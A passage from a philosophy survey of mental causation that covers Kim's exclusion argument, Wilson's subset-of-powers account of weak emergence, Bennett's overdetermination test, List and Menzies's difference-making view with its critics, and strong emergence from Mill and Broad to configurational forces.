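Thirst has the powers that make a difference to what a thirsty person does, but not those that depend on which neurons are involved. If N2 had realized her thirst, she would still have reached for the glass, but the electrode at site 1 would have detected no signal. N2 also has powers to affect other cells, which are not listed here.

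Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, builds her definition of weak emergence on this pattern. A particular feature weakly emerges from another on a given occasion if it depends on the other at that time, in a system made of nothing but matter, and has some but not all of the other's powers. With 𝒫 for the set of powers that a state has on the occasion, the condition is

$$\varnothing \neq \mathcal{P}(T) \subsetneq \mathcal{P}(N_1)$$

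If thirst had no causal powers, it would be an epiphenomenon. If it had exactly the same powers as N1, Kim's causal inheritance principle would be right. If it had any power that N1 lacks, it would be strongly emergent.

Thirst is distinct from N1 because it has fewer powers. If T and N1 were one property instance, they would have exactly the same powers, but N1 can produce the signal at site 1 and thirst can't. Kim assumes that we have reason to accept a distinct property only if it can do something its realizer cannot. Wilson replies that a distinctive profile, meaning a particular selection of powers, is enough, and that psychology's generalizations follow that selection. Her own example is much like the woman's. Wilson would still have reached for the Fresca, a soft drink, if her thirst had been realized differently.

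The exclusion argument then fails because T and N1 share a single power to move the arm, and the woman exercises it once. When two bullets cause one death, by contrast, two powers are at work. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, compares the shared power to two people paying a bridge toll with one five-dollar bill from a shared piggy bank, so that both have paid but the toll has been paid only once.

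If thirst lacks two of N1's powers, as the subset account says, this thirst can't be the same event as this N1, so Wilson rejects the Macdonalds' claim that the instances are identical. They also disagree about whether the woman's thirst produced the electrode's signal. The Macdonalds hold that it did, since her thirst was the neural event that produced the signal, while Wilson holds that only N1 produced it.

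### Bennett's test: removing one cause at a time

Bennett's own answer, which she first gave in 2003, does without a list of powers. She asks what would have happened if each cause had occurred without the other. Two causes overdetermine an effect, she proposes, only if the effect would still have followed in both cases. For T, N1 and the reaching R, that means both of these must be true, and not vacuously:

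$$(O1)\quad (T \wedge \neg N_1)\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow R$$
$$(O2)\quad (N_1 \wedge \neg T)\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow R$$

The arrow with the box means "if it had been the case that …, it would have been the case that …". By the usual rules, such a conditional is vacuously true when its "if" clause describes an impossible situation. For example, "If there had been a round square, it would have rained" counts as true only because there could never have been a round square.

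In a firing squad, had either marksman fired without the other, the prisoner would still have died. Other arrangements give different answers:

| Case | The effect if only A occurs | The effect if only B occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are two fatal shots | follows | follows |
| A is a cause, B is not | follows | does not follow |
| A and B are joint causes, such as striking a match and oxygen | does not follow | does not follow |
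| A and B are one event under two names | no such situation | no such situation |
| A is thirst, B is N1 | probably follows | no such situation, or does not follow |

It is easy to imagine the woman being thirsty without N1. She would probably have been in N2 instead, and would still have reached for the glass. Whether her reaching is overdetermined therefore depends on O2, which concerns N1 without thirst. If N1 includes enough of her brain and body to guarantee thirst, then N1 without thirst is impossible and O2 is vacuous. If "N1" names only a local firing pattern, the pattern could occur without thirst, for instance in a dish of cells, but it would have no arm to move there, so O2 is false. Either way the test's condition fails, and her reaching is not overdetermined.

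The test relies on physicalism here. For a dualist who accepts closure, only a law of nature ties thirst to N1. The smallest change that would give N1 without thirst is therefore one small breach of that law, with every neuron and muscle unchanged. The neurons would still have been sufficient for the movement, and the woman would still have reached. O2 is then true and not vacuous, so the test gives the dualist no way to deny overdetermination. Bennett concludes that the exclusion argument is a problem for dualists but not for non-reductive physicalists.

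The test faces counterexamples. In one that Bennett credits to Martin Jones, two marksmen, Billy and Suzy, shoot at a victim. Billy fires at the victim only after he sees that Suzy has fired. If she doesn't fire, he shoots into the air. Both fire, and because Billy stands closer, the two bullets arrive together. This is plainly overdetermination, yet if Billy had fired without Suzy, the victim would have lived. Bennett answers that the cause is Billy's firing *at the victim*, which would have killed the victim on its own, or else that some later pair of events overdetermines the death.

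Wilson's simpler case doesn't seem to be a counterexample. In it, Billy and Suzy agree that each will throw at a window only if the other does. The test depends on what would have happened if Billy had thrown and Suzy had not. Billy would have violated the agreement, but the window would still have broken.

Her objection about necessity has more force. Some strong emergentists hold that properties have their laws essentially, so that N1 brings about thirst in every possible world where it exists. O2 is then vacuous for them as well, and the test no longer separates them from physicalists. Bennett anticipated this. She doubts that such a view is coherent, but if it is, she will let its defenders use her solution, because the solution depends on the necessary connection.

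Wilson also points to physicalists who think that N1 might have had different powers under different laws. N1 could then occur without filling the role of thirst, and both conditionals might be true. This seems less damaging, because part of the role of thirst is to cause drinking. Where N1 doesn't fill that role, there is little reason to expect the woman to reach for the glass.

A more general worry is that philosophers disagree about how to judge which possible situations are closest to the actual one, and their judgements vary with context. Bennett relies on David Lewis's method, on which a situation with a small local breach of law is closer than one with a large change in the facts. Wilson counts it as an advantage of the subset account that it doesn't depend on any such method.

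### Is there a second property at all?

If N1 has all five powers, and three of them are enough for everything thirst does, there may be no need to count thirst as a separate property. "Thirsty" might just be a short description of N1, N2 and N3 that omits their differences, and omitting details from a description doesn't create a property. John Heil suggests that a word like "red" applies to things because their lower-level features are inexactly similar, without referring to any higher-level feature. Alyssa Ney points out that the subset account doesn't rule out this kind of reading.

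Wilson concedes the point but denies that she has to rule it out. Scientists classify things by higher-level properties and state laws about them, and she thinks the sceptic must give a reason not to take this at face value. She replies to Heil that the similarities may themselves be higher-level features. This won't satisfy those who put great weight on parsimony, and it is hard to see what would. But if the subset account answers the exclusion argument, the only objection left to thirst as a higher-level property is parsimony, which counts equally against rigidity and temperature.

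A subtler way to do without the higher-level property is to accept the three powers but assign them to some lower-level property. Suppose N1 consists of one group of cells firing while another stays silent. The firing alone is also a neural property, and it might have only some of N1's powers. Wilson adopts the philosopher Umut Baysan's reply that the parts of such a combination are more basic than the combination, so they don't depend on it as thirst depends on N1.

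Another candidate is the disjunctive property of being in N1 or N2 or N3, which Kim was willing to consider. The woman has that property by being in N1, so this instance has all five powers, two more than her thirst has. The reply shows that the subset account is consistent, but it would not have persuaded Kim, who would never have agreed that her thirst has only three powers.

Wilson's best argument here may be about information. Using the laws of physics to predict what a brain will do next requires many details that "thirsty" leaves out. Thirst may follow from the physical facts, but one can't use those laws to make the prediction from thirst alone. That is a reason not to count thirst as a lower-level property, even if it depends entirely on lower-level properties.

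The three powers do nothing that the five don't, and Bennett, who criticizes Wilson on other points, thinks she is right to accept this. Anyone who demands an effect of thirst that N1 could not produce is demanding strong emergence. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* argues that finding out whether the subset account leads to problematic overdetermination requires a serious look at the metaphysics of causation. Much depends on whether a shared power really is a single power.

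### Pebbles in a bucket

Bennett's main complaint about the subset account concerns this point. Thirst's having fewer powers than N1 isn't enough to rule out overdetermination. A rock has fewer powers than a phone of the same size, since only the phone can call a taxi, but a rock and a phone thrown together can overdetermine the breaking of a window. Having exactly similar powers isn't enough either. Two matching rocks that hit nearly the same spot with the same force have powers alike in almost every respect, and they are a standard case of overdetermination.

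So thirst's power to move the arm has to be the same power as N1's, just as the five-dollar bill is the same bill whichever friend hands it over. Powers must then be things we can count and tell apart. Bennett finds it hard not to picture them as pebbles in a bucket, and she regards that as a serious commitment about what exists. Wilson had said that her talk of powers is shorthand for what a feature contributes to an effect and assumes no controversial theory. Bennett asks whether Wilson can keep both this neutrality and the solution.

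Wilson answers that even someone who thinks causation is nothing but regularity can make sense of sharing a power. They can say that the regularities involving thirst and N1 overlap because they concern the same effect in the same circumstances, and can look to broader patterns of regularity for further support. Wilson also corrects one part of Bennett's picture by saying that thirst and N1 are two causes of the reaching, with overlapping contributions, and that the shared power is not the real cause.

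This answer leaves much of the difficulty unresolved. Two matching rocks also produce a single effect in a single set of circumstances, so the broader patterns have to explain why the rocks make two contributions while thirst and N1 make one. The obvious difference is that each rock can fly without the other, while N1 can't occur without thirst. But Bennett's test relies on that same fact. The subset account was meant to explain why thirst and N1 don't compete, but on its neutral reading it seems to need the counterfactuals it was supposed to improve on. Treating powers as real, countable things gives a deeper explanation, but it has the drawback Bennett identifies.

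She also observes that the definition assumes thirst has effects, because it requires thirst to have at least one causal power. Anyone who suspects that thirst is an epiphenomenon will deny that it is weakly emergent. Wilson agrees that the definition doesn't prove anything about particular cases, and she argues for those separately. For complex systems, she appeals to mathematical methods that eliminate microscopic degrees of freedom (the independent quantities needed to specify a system's state). Her main argument about conscious perceptions is that they are determinables.

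Bennett's own test also assumes causal efficacy, but she doesn't think a reply to Kim has to prove it. Kim objects that thirst is excluded as a cause because N1 already causes the effect, not that thirst is the wrong kind of thing to cause it. A reply only has to show that N1 causing the effect doesn't prevent thirst from causing it too.

If any of these accounts is right, the woman reached for the glass because she was thirsty, and her reaching also had a complete physical cause. But on these accounts, her thirst has no power to move her arm independently of her neurons. Bennett says physicalists have to give up that power whatever they think of the exclusion argument, because physicalism itself rules it out. Someone who thinks real agency requires such a power can become a dualist, but must then either deny that physics is closed or accept that there are two independent causes every time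 a thirsty person takes a drink.

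## Causes as difference-makers: when the higher level is the better cause

When a bullet kills a man, it carries momentum into his body. Some philosophers think of causation as production, a continuous process like this one that leads from the cause to the effect and perhaps transfers energy on the way. Others think of it as dependence, so that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Production and dependence usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. If a woman is thirsty because she left her water bottle at home, her thirst depends on the bottle's absence, although nothing passed from the bottle to her.

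Kim's argument draws on the view of causation as production. If causes deliver something to their effects, it makes sense to ask what thirst contributes once N1 has moved the arm. Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, quote a 2002 reply in which Kim agrees that his thinking about mental causation involves production, though he had also written that one can appreciate the exclusion problem without a mechanical picture of causes. Philosophers who view causation as dependence ask instead whether the woman's reaching depended on her thirst or on N1. Some conclude that it depended on the thirst alone, which would make thirst the better cause, not just an additional one.

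### Too much detail

Yablo's pigeon, Sophie, pecks at anything red and at nothing else, and she has just pecked at a scarlet target. If scarlet doesn't exclude red as a cause, there are two candidate causes, the target's being scarlet and its being red. "The scarlet colour caused her to peck" leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks the statement about red is at least preferable, and he also makes the stronger claim that it is true and the statement about scarlet is false. In his view, causes must be proportional to their effects, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more.

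List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), illustrate both halves of this requirement with a drug that cures an illness at 150 mg or more and does nothing at lower doses. If a patient takes 150 mg and recovers, what made the difference?

| Proposed cause | With it, do similar patients always recover? | Without it, do they always stay ill? |
|---|---|---|
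| A dose above 50 mg | no, 100 mg is too little | yes |
| A dose of at least 150 mg | yes | yes |
| A dose of exactly 150 mg | yes | no, 200 mg also works |

They turn the two column headings into a definition. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if

$$(i)\quad F\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow G \qquad\qquad (ii)\quad \neg F\;\Box\!\!\rightarrow \neg G$$

The arrow means the same as in Bennett's test. Condition (i) holds if G is present in all the possible situations with F that are most similar to the actual one. Condition (ii) depends on the most similar situations without F.

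List and Menzies change one detail of David Lewis's theory of such conditionals. For Lewis, no other situation is as close to the actual situation as that situation itself, so (i) is true whenever F and G both occur. A dose above 50 mg would then satisfy (i), because this patient took one and recovered. List and Menzies allow other situations to count as equally close, so that (i) can rule out causes that are too general.

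### Thirst against N1

Suppose that N1 realized the woman's thirst this afternoon, but that N2 or N3 could easily have done so, and that she would have reached for the glass in any of the three states. Thirst is the difference-maker because it meets both conditions. In nearby situations, she reaches whenever she is thirsty and leaves the glass alone when she isn't. N1 is not the difference-maker because it meets condition (i) but fails condition (ii). Without N1, she would have been in N2 or N3 and would have reached anyway.

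List and Menzies call this downward exclusion. It occurs exactly when thirst meets both conditions and R still follows in at least some of the nearest situations where the woman is thirsty but not in N1. N1 is still sufficient for R, so closure holds if a "sufficient physical cause" need only be a physical condition that guarantees the effect, but it fails here if that condition must also make the difference to the effect.

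The result reverses if the woman has lost the use of her arm and reaches with a robotic one whose decoder responds to N1 but not to N2 or N3. Thirst then fails condition (i), because in some nearby situations she is thirsty and the robotic arm stays still. N1 meets both conditions, since the arm moves when N1 occurs and stays still when it doesn't. In this case the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one, as Kim said it would.

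Both can also pass. Suppose the decoder is the same, but putting her in N2 or N3 would have taken a larger change. Then she is in N1 in all the nearest situations where she is thirsty, so thirst again meets condition (i), and N1 still meets condition (ii).

| The arm | N2 and N3 | Does she reach in N2 or N3? | Difference-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | as close as N1 | yes | thirst |
| Robotic, responds only to N1 | as close as N1 | no | N1 |
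| Robotic, responds only to N1 | less close | no | both |

Kim regarded the exclusion principle as close to true by definition. On the difference-making account, however, whether one level excludes the other, and which level is excluded, varies from system to system. Finding out requires investigating what the arm would have done in the other neural states.

List and Menzies expect downward exclusion to be common, because people usually want a causal claim to hold under small changes in the circumstances. In one of Lewis's examples, he writes a letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The losing candidate moves to a distant city, marries there and has descendants, who eventually die. None of those deaths would have occurred without the letter, yet few people would call the letter their cause, since so many small accidents could have broken the chain. List and Menzies think sciences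 above physics similarly require their causal claims to hold however the cause is realized.

List and Menzies's real-life example is research by Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology, which recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. The group wrote a program that used firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Very different sequences of firing in individual cells can produce the same average rate, so List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention, rather than the exact firing pattern, caused the reach.

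But the average firing rate is also a neural property. *The chances of higher-level causation* (Kertész 2019) recounts Lawrence Shapiro's reply that this rate, not the exact pattern, realizes the intention. If so, the intention has only one realizer here, and the intention and the rate can both be causes. Kim could similarly reply that, in the woman's case, the disjunctive property of being in N1 or N2 or N3 passes both conditions whenever thirst does. Downward exclusion therefore rules out neural causes that are too specific, but it doesn't show that the remaining cause isn't neural.

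### Hemlock and other poisons

Strict proportionality has awkward consequences outside philosophy of mind. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, considers the claim that drinking hemlock caused Socrates to die. Other poisons would also have killed him, so hemlock fails condition (ii), and the cause would be his drinking poison. Similarly, a dog's bark would not count as the cause of a baby's waking if any sufficiently loud noise would have woken the baby. Most everyday causal claims would be false.

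List and Menzies could answer that the verdict depends on whether another poison was available. If hemlock was the only one in Athens, Socrates would have lived without it. McDonnell points out that the pigeon story doesn't mention whether another red target was available either, yet readers are supposed to see at once that scarlet is too specific. List and Menzies could also reply that the statement about hemlock is literally false but acceptable in conversation. That reply is hard to reconcile with the usual method of testing theories of causation, which relies on ordinary judgements about examples.

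McDonnell's other case is standard in the literature. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. If she had not thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Philosophers agree that Suzy's throw broke the window, but it fails condition (ii) because the window would have broken anyway. "A child's throw" meets the condition, since the window would not have broken if neither child had thrown.

List and Menzies set aside cases with a backup cause, but the repairs others have proposed for such cases don't suit their account. Lewis divided the process into steps. Suzy's throw made a difference to the rock's passing through a point in the air, and its passing through that point made a difference to the window's breaking. Each step is proportional, but the throw is still not proportional to the breaking, so anyone who requires causes to be proportional can't use this repair.

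Woodward instead holds fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, so the breaking does depend on Suzy. But if we likewise hold fixed the fact that the woman was not in N2 or N3, then without N1 she would not be thirsty and would not reach, so N1 would be a difference-maker after all. List and Menzies therefore need a reason to treat Billy differently from N2.

McDonnell concludes that proportionality improves explanations but is not a condition on causes. Woodward, whose theory of causation List and Menzies adapt, also denies that causes must be proportional to their effects. On this view, red explains Sophie's pecking better than scarlet does, though both caused it. This fits ordinary speech, but it means that proportionality can't be used to answer Kim, because his exclusion argument is about causes and not the quality of explanations.

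McDonald (2020), in *Strong Proportionality and Causal Claims*, defends the strict requirement against the charge that it contradicts ordinary causal claims. Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, takes a middle position, arguing that one half of the requirement is too strong. Still, the claim that hemlock killed Socrates seems more certain than any theory of causation that denies it.

### How close is the next realizer?

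Kertész accepts that causes are difference-makers but doubts that downward exclusion happens often. Downward exclusion requires the nearest alternative to N1 to be another realizer of thirst. This is easy to believe of colours, because the shades closest to scarlet are also red. But Menzies denied that thirst is related to N1 as red is to scarlet, so he needs some other reason to think the realizers of thirst are close to one another.

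Suppose that a human brain and a computer could have the same intention through quite different mechanisms. If the brain's mechanism were absent, the nearest alternative would probably be a slightly different brain without the intention, not a computer. The action would then not follow, so the brain's mechanism meets condition (ii), and both it and the intention are causes. Kertész argues that the same is true, on a smaller scale, of proteins involved in memory, because only a few of the possible chains of amino acids can do a given protein's job, and these differ from one another at many points. This example is weaker, because a protein often still works after a single amino acid is changed.

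Even if Kertész's objection is right, thirst still meets both conditions and still causes the reaching. List and Menzies would have to give up only the claim that N1 is not also a cause.

Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, finds a similar problem in the pigeon's own case. In the example, scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box and draw one at random. They draw the crimson disk, and Sophie pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Crimson therefore meets condition (ii), even though the exact shade still doesn't matter to her.

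Jäger also objects to the idea that other situations can be as close as the actual one. Anna bets Beth that if she flicks a switch, the light will come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the bulb was loose and the light might easily have failed. Ordinary speakers don't seem to check other situations once the "if" clause has come true. Yet in the case of the robotic arm, whether thirst is a cause depends on how close N2 is. List and Menzies give no rule for deciding how close it is, and a complete description of the woman's neurons wouldn't provide one. The question is therefore less purely empirical than they suggest.

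Jäger's own account, which develops Yablo's, has two different conditions:

- A state is *required* for an effect if the effect would have been absent whenever something more general had occurred without that state. (Jäger excludes artificial disjunctions such as "red or with a worm attached".)
- A state is *enough* for an effect if no more specific state is required for it.

A difference-making cause must be both sufficient and required for its effect. Crimson is not required for the pecking, because Sophie would also have pecked at a red disk of another shade, even if the box held no such disk. N1 is not required either, because the woman would still have reached if she had been thirsty without being in N1, however unlikely that was. The same reasoning applies to Kertész's brain and computer, so Jäger's conditions restore the downward exclusion that Kertész had removed.

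They also make Kim's exclusion principle true of difference-makers. If thirst is enough for R, nothing more specific is required for R, so N1 can't also be a difference-maker. When the woman uses her own arm, the principle therefore excludes N1 and not the thirst. The drawback is that thirst alone isn't enough for R. The woman also needs a working arm and a glass within reach, so the full cause becomes a long conjunction of everything the reaching required, with thirst as one part.

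Proportionality may be irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, reach this conclusion using measures from information theory. They find a related notion, specificity, much more informative.

### Is dependence enough?

Kim would not accept any of this as a refutation. He calls production "in many ways a stronger relation than mere counterfactual dependence", and holds that the problem of mental causation concerns production. Perhaps the woman would not have reached without her thirst, but if N1 alone produced the movement, that dependence seems too weak to give her thirst any real part in it.

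List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. Kim refers to Anscombe, who treats it as basic. Woodward suggests that a cause produces an effect if it would bring the effect about under a wide range of conditions, but this definition counts too many things as causes. A man who takes contraceptive pills will not become pregnant under any conditions, but the pills are not the reason. Difference-making has a clear definition. Researchers look for it in randomized trials, and people need to know about it when they want to control an outcome. Someone who wanted the woman to leave the glass alone would have to relieve her thirst, since replacing N1 with N2 would not stop her.

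This shows that difference-making matters, but not that production is unreal. The bullet seems connected to the death in a way that the forgotten bottle is not connected to the thirst. N1 may have produced the movement even though the movement depended on the thirst. Kim would say that this leaves the thirst causally idle, while List and Menzies would say that this dependence is all anyone should want from a cause.

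The dependence test does at least exclude some epiphenomena. If the dualist Bennett considered is right, the woman would still have reached even if she had not been thirsty, so her thirst fails condition (ii).

### What people say about plants on another planet

Kim claims that the exclusion problem arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard and colleagues tested this claim on people recruited online in the United States, leaving out anyone who failed simple comprehension questions.

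Experiment 1 had 68 participants. Some read about yorgis, plants on a fictional planet that give lizards arteritis, and others read a matching story about rocks. In one version, all yorgis consist of heavy alpha-molecules, which damage the lizards' arteries by bumping into them. In the other, some yorgis consist of sharp beta-molecules, which cut the arteries. A lizard then eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and becomes ill. Participants had to choose whether the plant caused the illness because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules.

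Participants clearly preferred the molecules when yorgis had one possible realizer, but had no significant preference when yorgis had two. This was true both of the whole group and of the 52 who agreed that a yorgi is nothing more than its molecules. If people thought as Kim does, they should have favoured the molecules more strongly with two realizers, not less.

The forced choice couldn't reveal whether people thought one cause excluded the other, so Experiment 2, with 322 participants, let them answer that both explanations were true. It also varied the wording, asking what "made the difference", what "caused" the effect or what "physically produced" it. "Both" was the most common answer under every wording, and asking about production did not make people significantly more likely to choose the molecules alone. Having two realizers raised the share who chose the higher-level cause alone,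 but they remained a minority.

In Experiment 3, which had 218 participants, the effect also had two realizers, because arteritis could be either stretched arteries or tiny holes. Participants said what had caused the arteritis and what had caused the holes. The table gives percentages for the "caused" wording, counting only participants who agreed that a yorgi (or rock) is nothing more than what it is made of.

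| Effect | Realizers of the cause | Lower level only | Higher level only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: arteritis, or a rock's buzzing | one | 19.4 | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| Experiment 2: arteritis, or a rock's buzzing | two | 10.0 | 20.0 | 70.0 |
| Experiment 3: arteritis | one | 23.8 | 4.8 | 71.4 |
| Experiment 3: arteritis | two | 16.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 |
| Experiment 3: tiny holes | one | 19.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 |
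| Experiment 3: tiny holes | two | 64.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |

The last row is the exception. When yorgis could cause either kind of damage, most people said that only the molecules caused the holes. This fits condition (i), because being a yorgi doesn't guarantee holes. But most people also accepted the molecules as a cause of arteritis, even though the other kind would have caused it too, so they didn't apply condition (ii). Their answers resemble the ordinary view that hemlock killed Socrates.

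The answers also count against stage one of Kim's argument, the claim that a cause of a higher-level effect must also cause that effect's realizer. Some participants read about two realizers and accepted that being a yorgi was a cause of the arteritis. More of them denied than accepted that it caused the holes, though the difference was not statistically significant.

These results matter to Kim's argument to the extent that it relies on what people find obvious. They make it hard to maintain that the exclusion principle is part of the ordinary concept of a cause. They cannot show that the principle is false, since most people could be wrong about causation, and a philosopher could defend the principle on theoretical grounds. They also don't refute List and Menzies, whose main argument for difference-making is that it is useful in science. The word "because" in the answers may have led some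 participants to pick the better explanation rather than the cause. Blanchard and colleagues chose plants and rocks because many people may not believe that feelings are physical, so the same participants might have answered differently about thirst.

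## Strong emergence: new fundamental powers, and whether physics leaves room for them

The replies to Kim so far have accepted closure, but strong emergentists reject it. On their view, the exclusion argument fails at its second step because N1 is not a sufficient physical cause of the reaching. A physicist who knew the position of every particle in the woman's body, and every force except the one that comes with her thirst (T), would calculate the wrong path for her hand.

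### Laws that appear only in combination

The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843). Its chapter "Of the Composition of Causes" begins with forces. If one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other, so we can work out their joint effect from what each does alone. Mill saw the same pattern where causes oppose each other. A stream and a drain may leave a reservoir as full as before, but each has moved as much water as it would have moved alone.

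Chemistry looked different to Mill because he could find no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen in water, and living bodies looked more different still. He concluded that some combinations produce new laws, which he called heteropathic. He thought these could "supersede one portion of the previous laws" while the rest still held. A plant, for example, weighs exactly as much as its chemical ingredients, even though it can do things they can't. Mill also hoped that chemists would one day find rules for predicting which new laws a combination would produce. If they did, chemistry would become a deductive science, and its laws would be less fundamental than they had seemed.

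In 1920, Samuel Alexander asked investigators to accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", because nothing explains them. His view of the mind was milder than this suggests. *The Clue to Quality*, a chapter of the same work, treats a mental process and its neural process as one process, which the person experiences from inside and a physiologist observes from outside. Alexander rejects epiphenomenalism because he thinks a neural process would lose its specific neural character if it stopped being mental. Without thirst, for example, the neural process N1 would be a different brain state. Many non-reductive physicalists could agree with that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him close to weak emergence, although he also held that life brings special laws of behaviour.

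C. D. Broad gave the doctrine its most exact form. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, considers wholes whose constituents A, B and C stand in a relation R, which he writes R(A, B, C). A characteristic property of such wholes is emergent if it meets two conditions:

- All wholes of the form R(A, B, C) have the property.
- Nobody could deduce the property, even in theory, from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other forms.

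So the structure determines the property, but only someone who has examined wholes with that structure can know which property that is. A clock's behaviour is not emergent, because someone who had never seen a clock could predict it from what springs, wheels and pendulums do elsewhere. Silver chloride was a more promising candidate for emergence because, as far as chemists knew in 1925, studying every other compound of silver and every other compound of chlorine would not have revealed how it behaves.

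To distinguish emergence from mere difficulty, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who can see atoms and do any calculation. The archangel could deduce the properties of silver chloride from the structure of its atoms if chemistry is mechanistic, but would have to examine a sample if those properties are emergent. Broad thought smells were emergent even if chemistry is mechanistic, because the archangel could work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose but not what it smells like.

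Broad used the term *trans-ordinal* for a law that links a structure to an emergent property, because such a law connects things of one order, such as atoms, with things of the next, such as compounds. A trans-ordinal law is ultimate, meaning that it is not a special case of any wider law, and it does not require an extra ingredient. The biologist Hans Driesch had claimed that living things contain such an ingredient, the entelechy, but Broad remarked that nobody had ever isolated one or passed one from a living man into a corpse.

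Broad also pointed out that people learn even the simple addition of effects from experience. Two taps that share a pipe, for example, may deliver less water together than the sum of what each delivers alone. Mechanists assume that the rules of combination they have learned from simple wholes hold for all wholes, but Broad did not consider this self-evident.

Thirst fits Broad's scheme awkwardly. He says that nothing other than silver chloride has its characteristic properties, whereas thirst occurs with states N1, N2 and N3. Thirst would seem to need three ultimate laws, and nothing would explain why all three lead to the same property. A single law could cover all three states, but then a neuroscientist could ask what the states have in common.

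### Forces that depend on arrangement

In 1992 the philosopher Brian McLaughlin restated the British emergentists' view in terms of forces. A *configurational force* is a fundamental force that particles exert only in certain arrangements. In Newton's mechanics, the equation for particle i in the woman's brain would be

$$m_i\,\ddot{x}_i = F_i^{\text{grav}} + F_i^{\text{em}} + F_i^{\text{conf}}(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

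The last term depends on the positions of all n particles, and it is zero unless they form something like N1. Newton's second law sets no limit on the kinds of force that contribute to the total. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any basic chemical or biological force would be one more term in the sum. Schrödinger's equation doesn't limit the kinds of energy either, since it takes energies as input and physicists have to discover which ones exist. McLaughlin concluded that the emergentists' theory was coherent but false. He thought they had made no philosophical mistake, but he saw "not a scintilla of evidence" for such forces.

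He attributed the movement's decline to quantum mechanics. In 1927, two years after Broad's book, Walter Heitler and Fritz London derived the bond between two hydrogen atoms from the electrical forces among their electrons and nuclei, together with the new quantum rules. Chemical bonding had looked like the best example of something people could learn only from samples. For the same molecule, calculated and measured values of the energy needed to pull the two atoms apart now agree to about one part in a billion, so a configurational force in hydrogen could change that energy by no more than this.

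Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, deny that quantum mechanics brought down British emergentism. They found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to it. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler cited quantum theory in 1926 as a sign that scientists were beginning to recognize emergence, and Niels Bohr wrote in 1933 that biologists must take life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. They attribute the movement's decline to philosophers. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926, much as Kim did later, that emergentism must turn into either reductive materialism or dualism. The logical empiricists, who wanted a unified science, rejected the emergentists' "natural piety", their willingness to accept emergence without explanation.

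This may well be right about the history, but it does little to show that configurational forces exist. Hilbert and Sartenaer do not challenge McLaughlin's claim that there are none, and Bohr's opinion about life is not evidence about the forces inside a cell.

### What has the new power?

Later strong emergentists agree that something fundamental appears with complexity, but they disagree about what it belongs to and how it arises. Wilson lists at least seven proposals just for how emergent features depend on their basis.

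For Broad, N1 and the thirst occur together, whereas Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong (2005) treat emergence as a process in time. On their account, once the woman's neurons have the right organization, they jointly cause her thirst, which then helps cause what her brain does next. Her particles always had the disposition to produce thirst, but only the right structure triggers it. Someone with complete knowledge of the universe before the first brains formed would have had no hint of this disposition. If the causation involves chance, one person could be thirsty while another in exactly the same neural state is not, so supervenience could fail.

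Wilson holds that T is strongly emergent if it has a power that N1 lacks, and treats a power as new relative to a list of fundamental interactions. The current list is gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear interactions. If moving the arm involved a further interaction that occurred only with thirst, the power to move it would be new relative to that list. Physicists have added to the list before, when they introduced the weak interaction in the twentieth century because the known forces could not account for one kind of radioactive decay.

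Carl Gillett (2016) attributes the new powers to the parts. An ion in the woman's brain would have a power that it does not have under the laws of simpler systems, and would have it because it is part of a thirsty brain. Gillett says that the thirst "non-productively" determines what the ion can do, without pushing it. This avoids having a whole cause the arrangement of its own parts at a single instant, which Kim found incoherent. But the relation that replaces it is obscure, and Hilbert and Sartenaer call it elusive. Closure fails here too, since the laws that hold in simple systems no longer settle what the ion does.

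Yates (2016), in *Demystifying Emergence*, uses a much more ordinary example, the shape of a water molecule. The molecule is bent, with an angle θ of about 104.5° between its two bonds. Each bond has a positive and a negative end, and the bend prevents the two from cancelling, so the whole molecule has a dipole moment of roughly

$$\mu = 2\,\mu_{\text{OH}}\cos(\theta/2)$$

If a water molecule were straight, its bond angle θ would be 180° and its dipole moment μ would be zero. Because of their dipole moment, water molecules line up in an electric field, and water is liquid at room temperature. Yates argues that the molecule has these powers because of its geometry. Being bent is a spatial property and not a causal role, so it does not get its powers from a realizer that fills a role.

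But the formula is a vector sum of the two bonds' contributions, and Mill used this same pattern to illustrate the absence of new laws. Someone who knew only the charges and their positions could also predict how the molecule would turn in a field. The example is a good one for weak emergentists, who already think that shape can explain things that are hard to see in the microscopic detail. It gives no reason to expect any particle to depart from the known laws.

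Accounts that tie new powers to complex structures also face a problem about boundaries. A fundamental law would presumably need an exact condition, but brains have fuzzy edges, and a cell can be a borderline part of N1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that the new properties must therefore belong to something without fuzzy edges, such as a non-physical mind. That would make strong emergence a form of dualism, a conclusion O'Connor resists.

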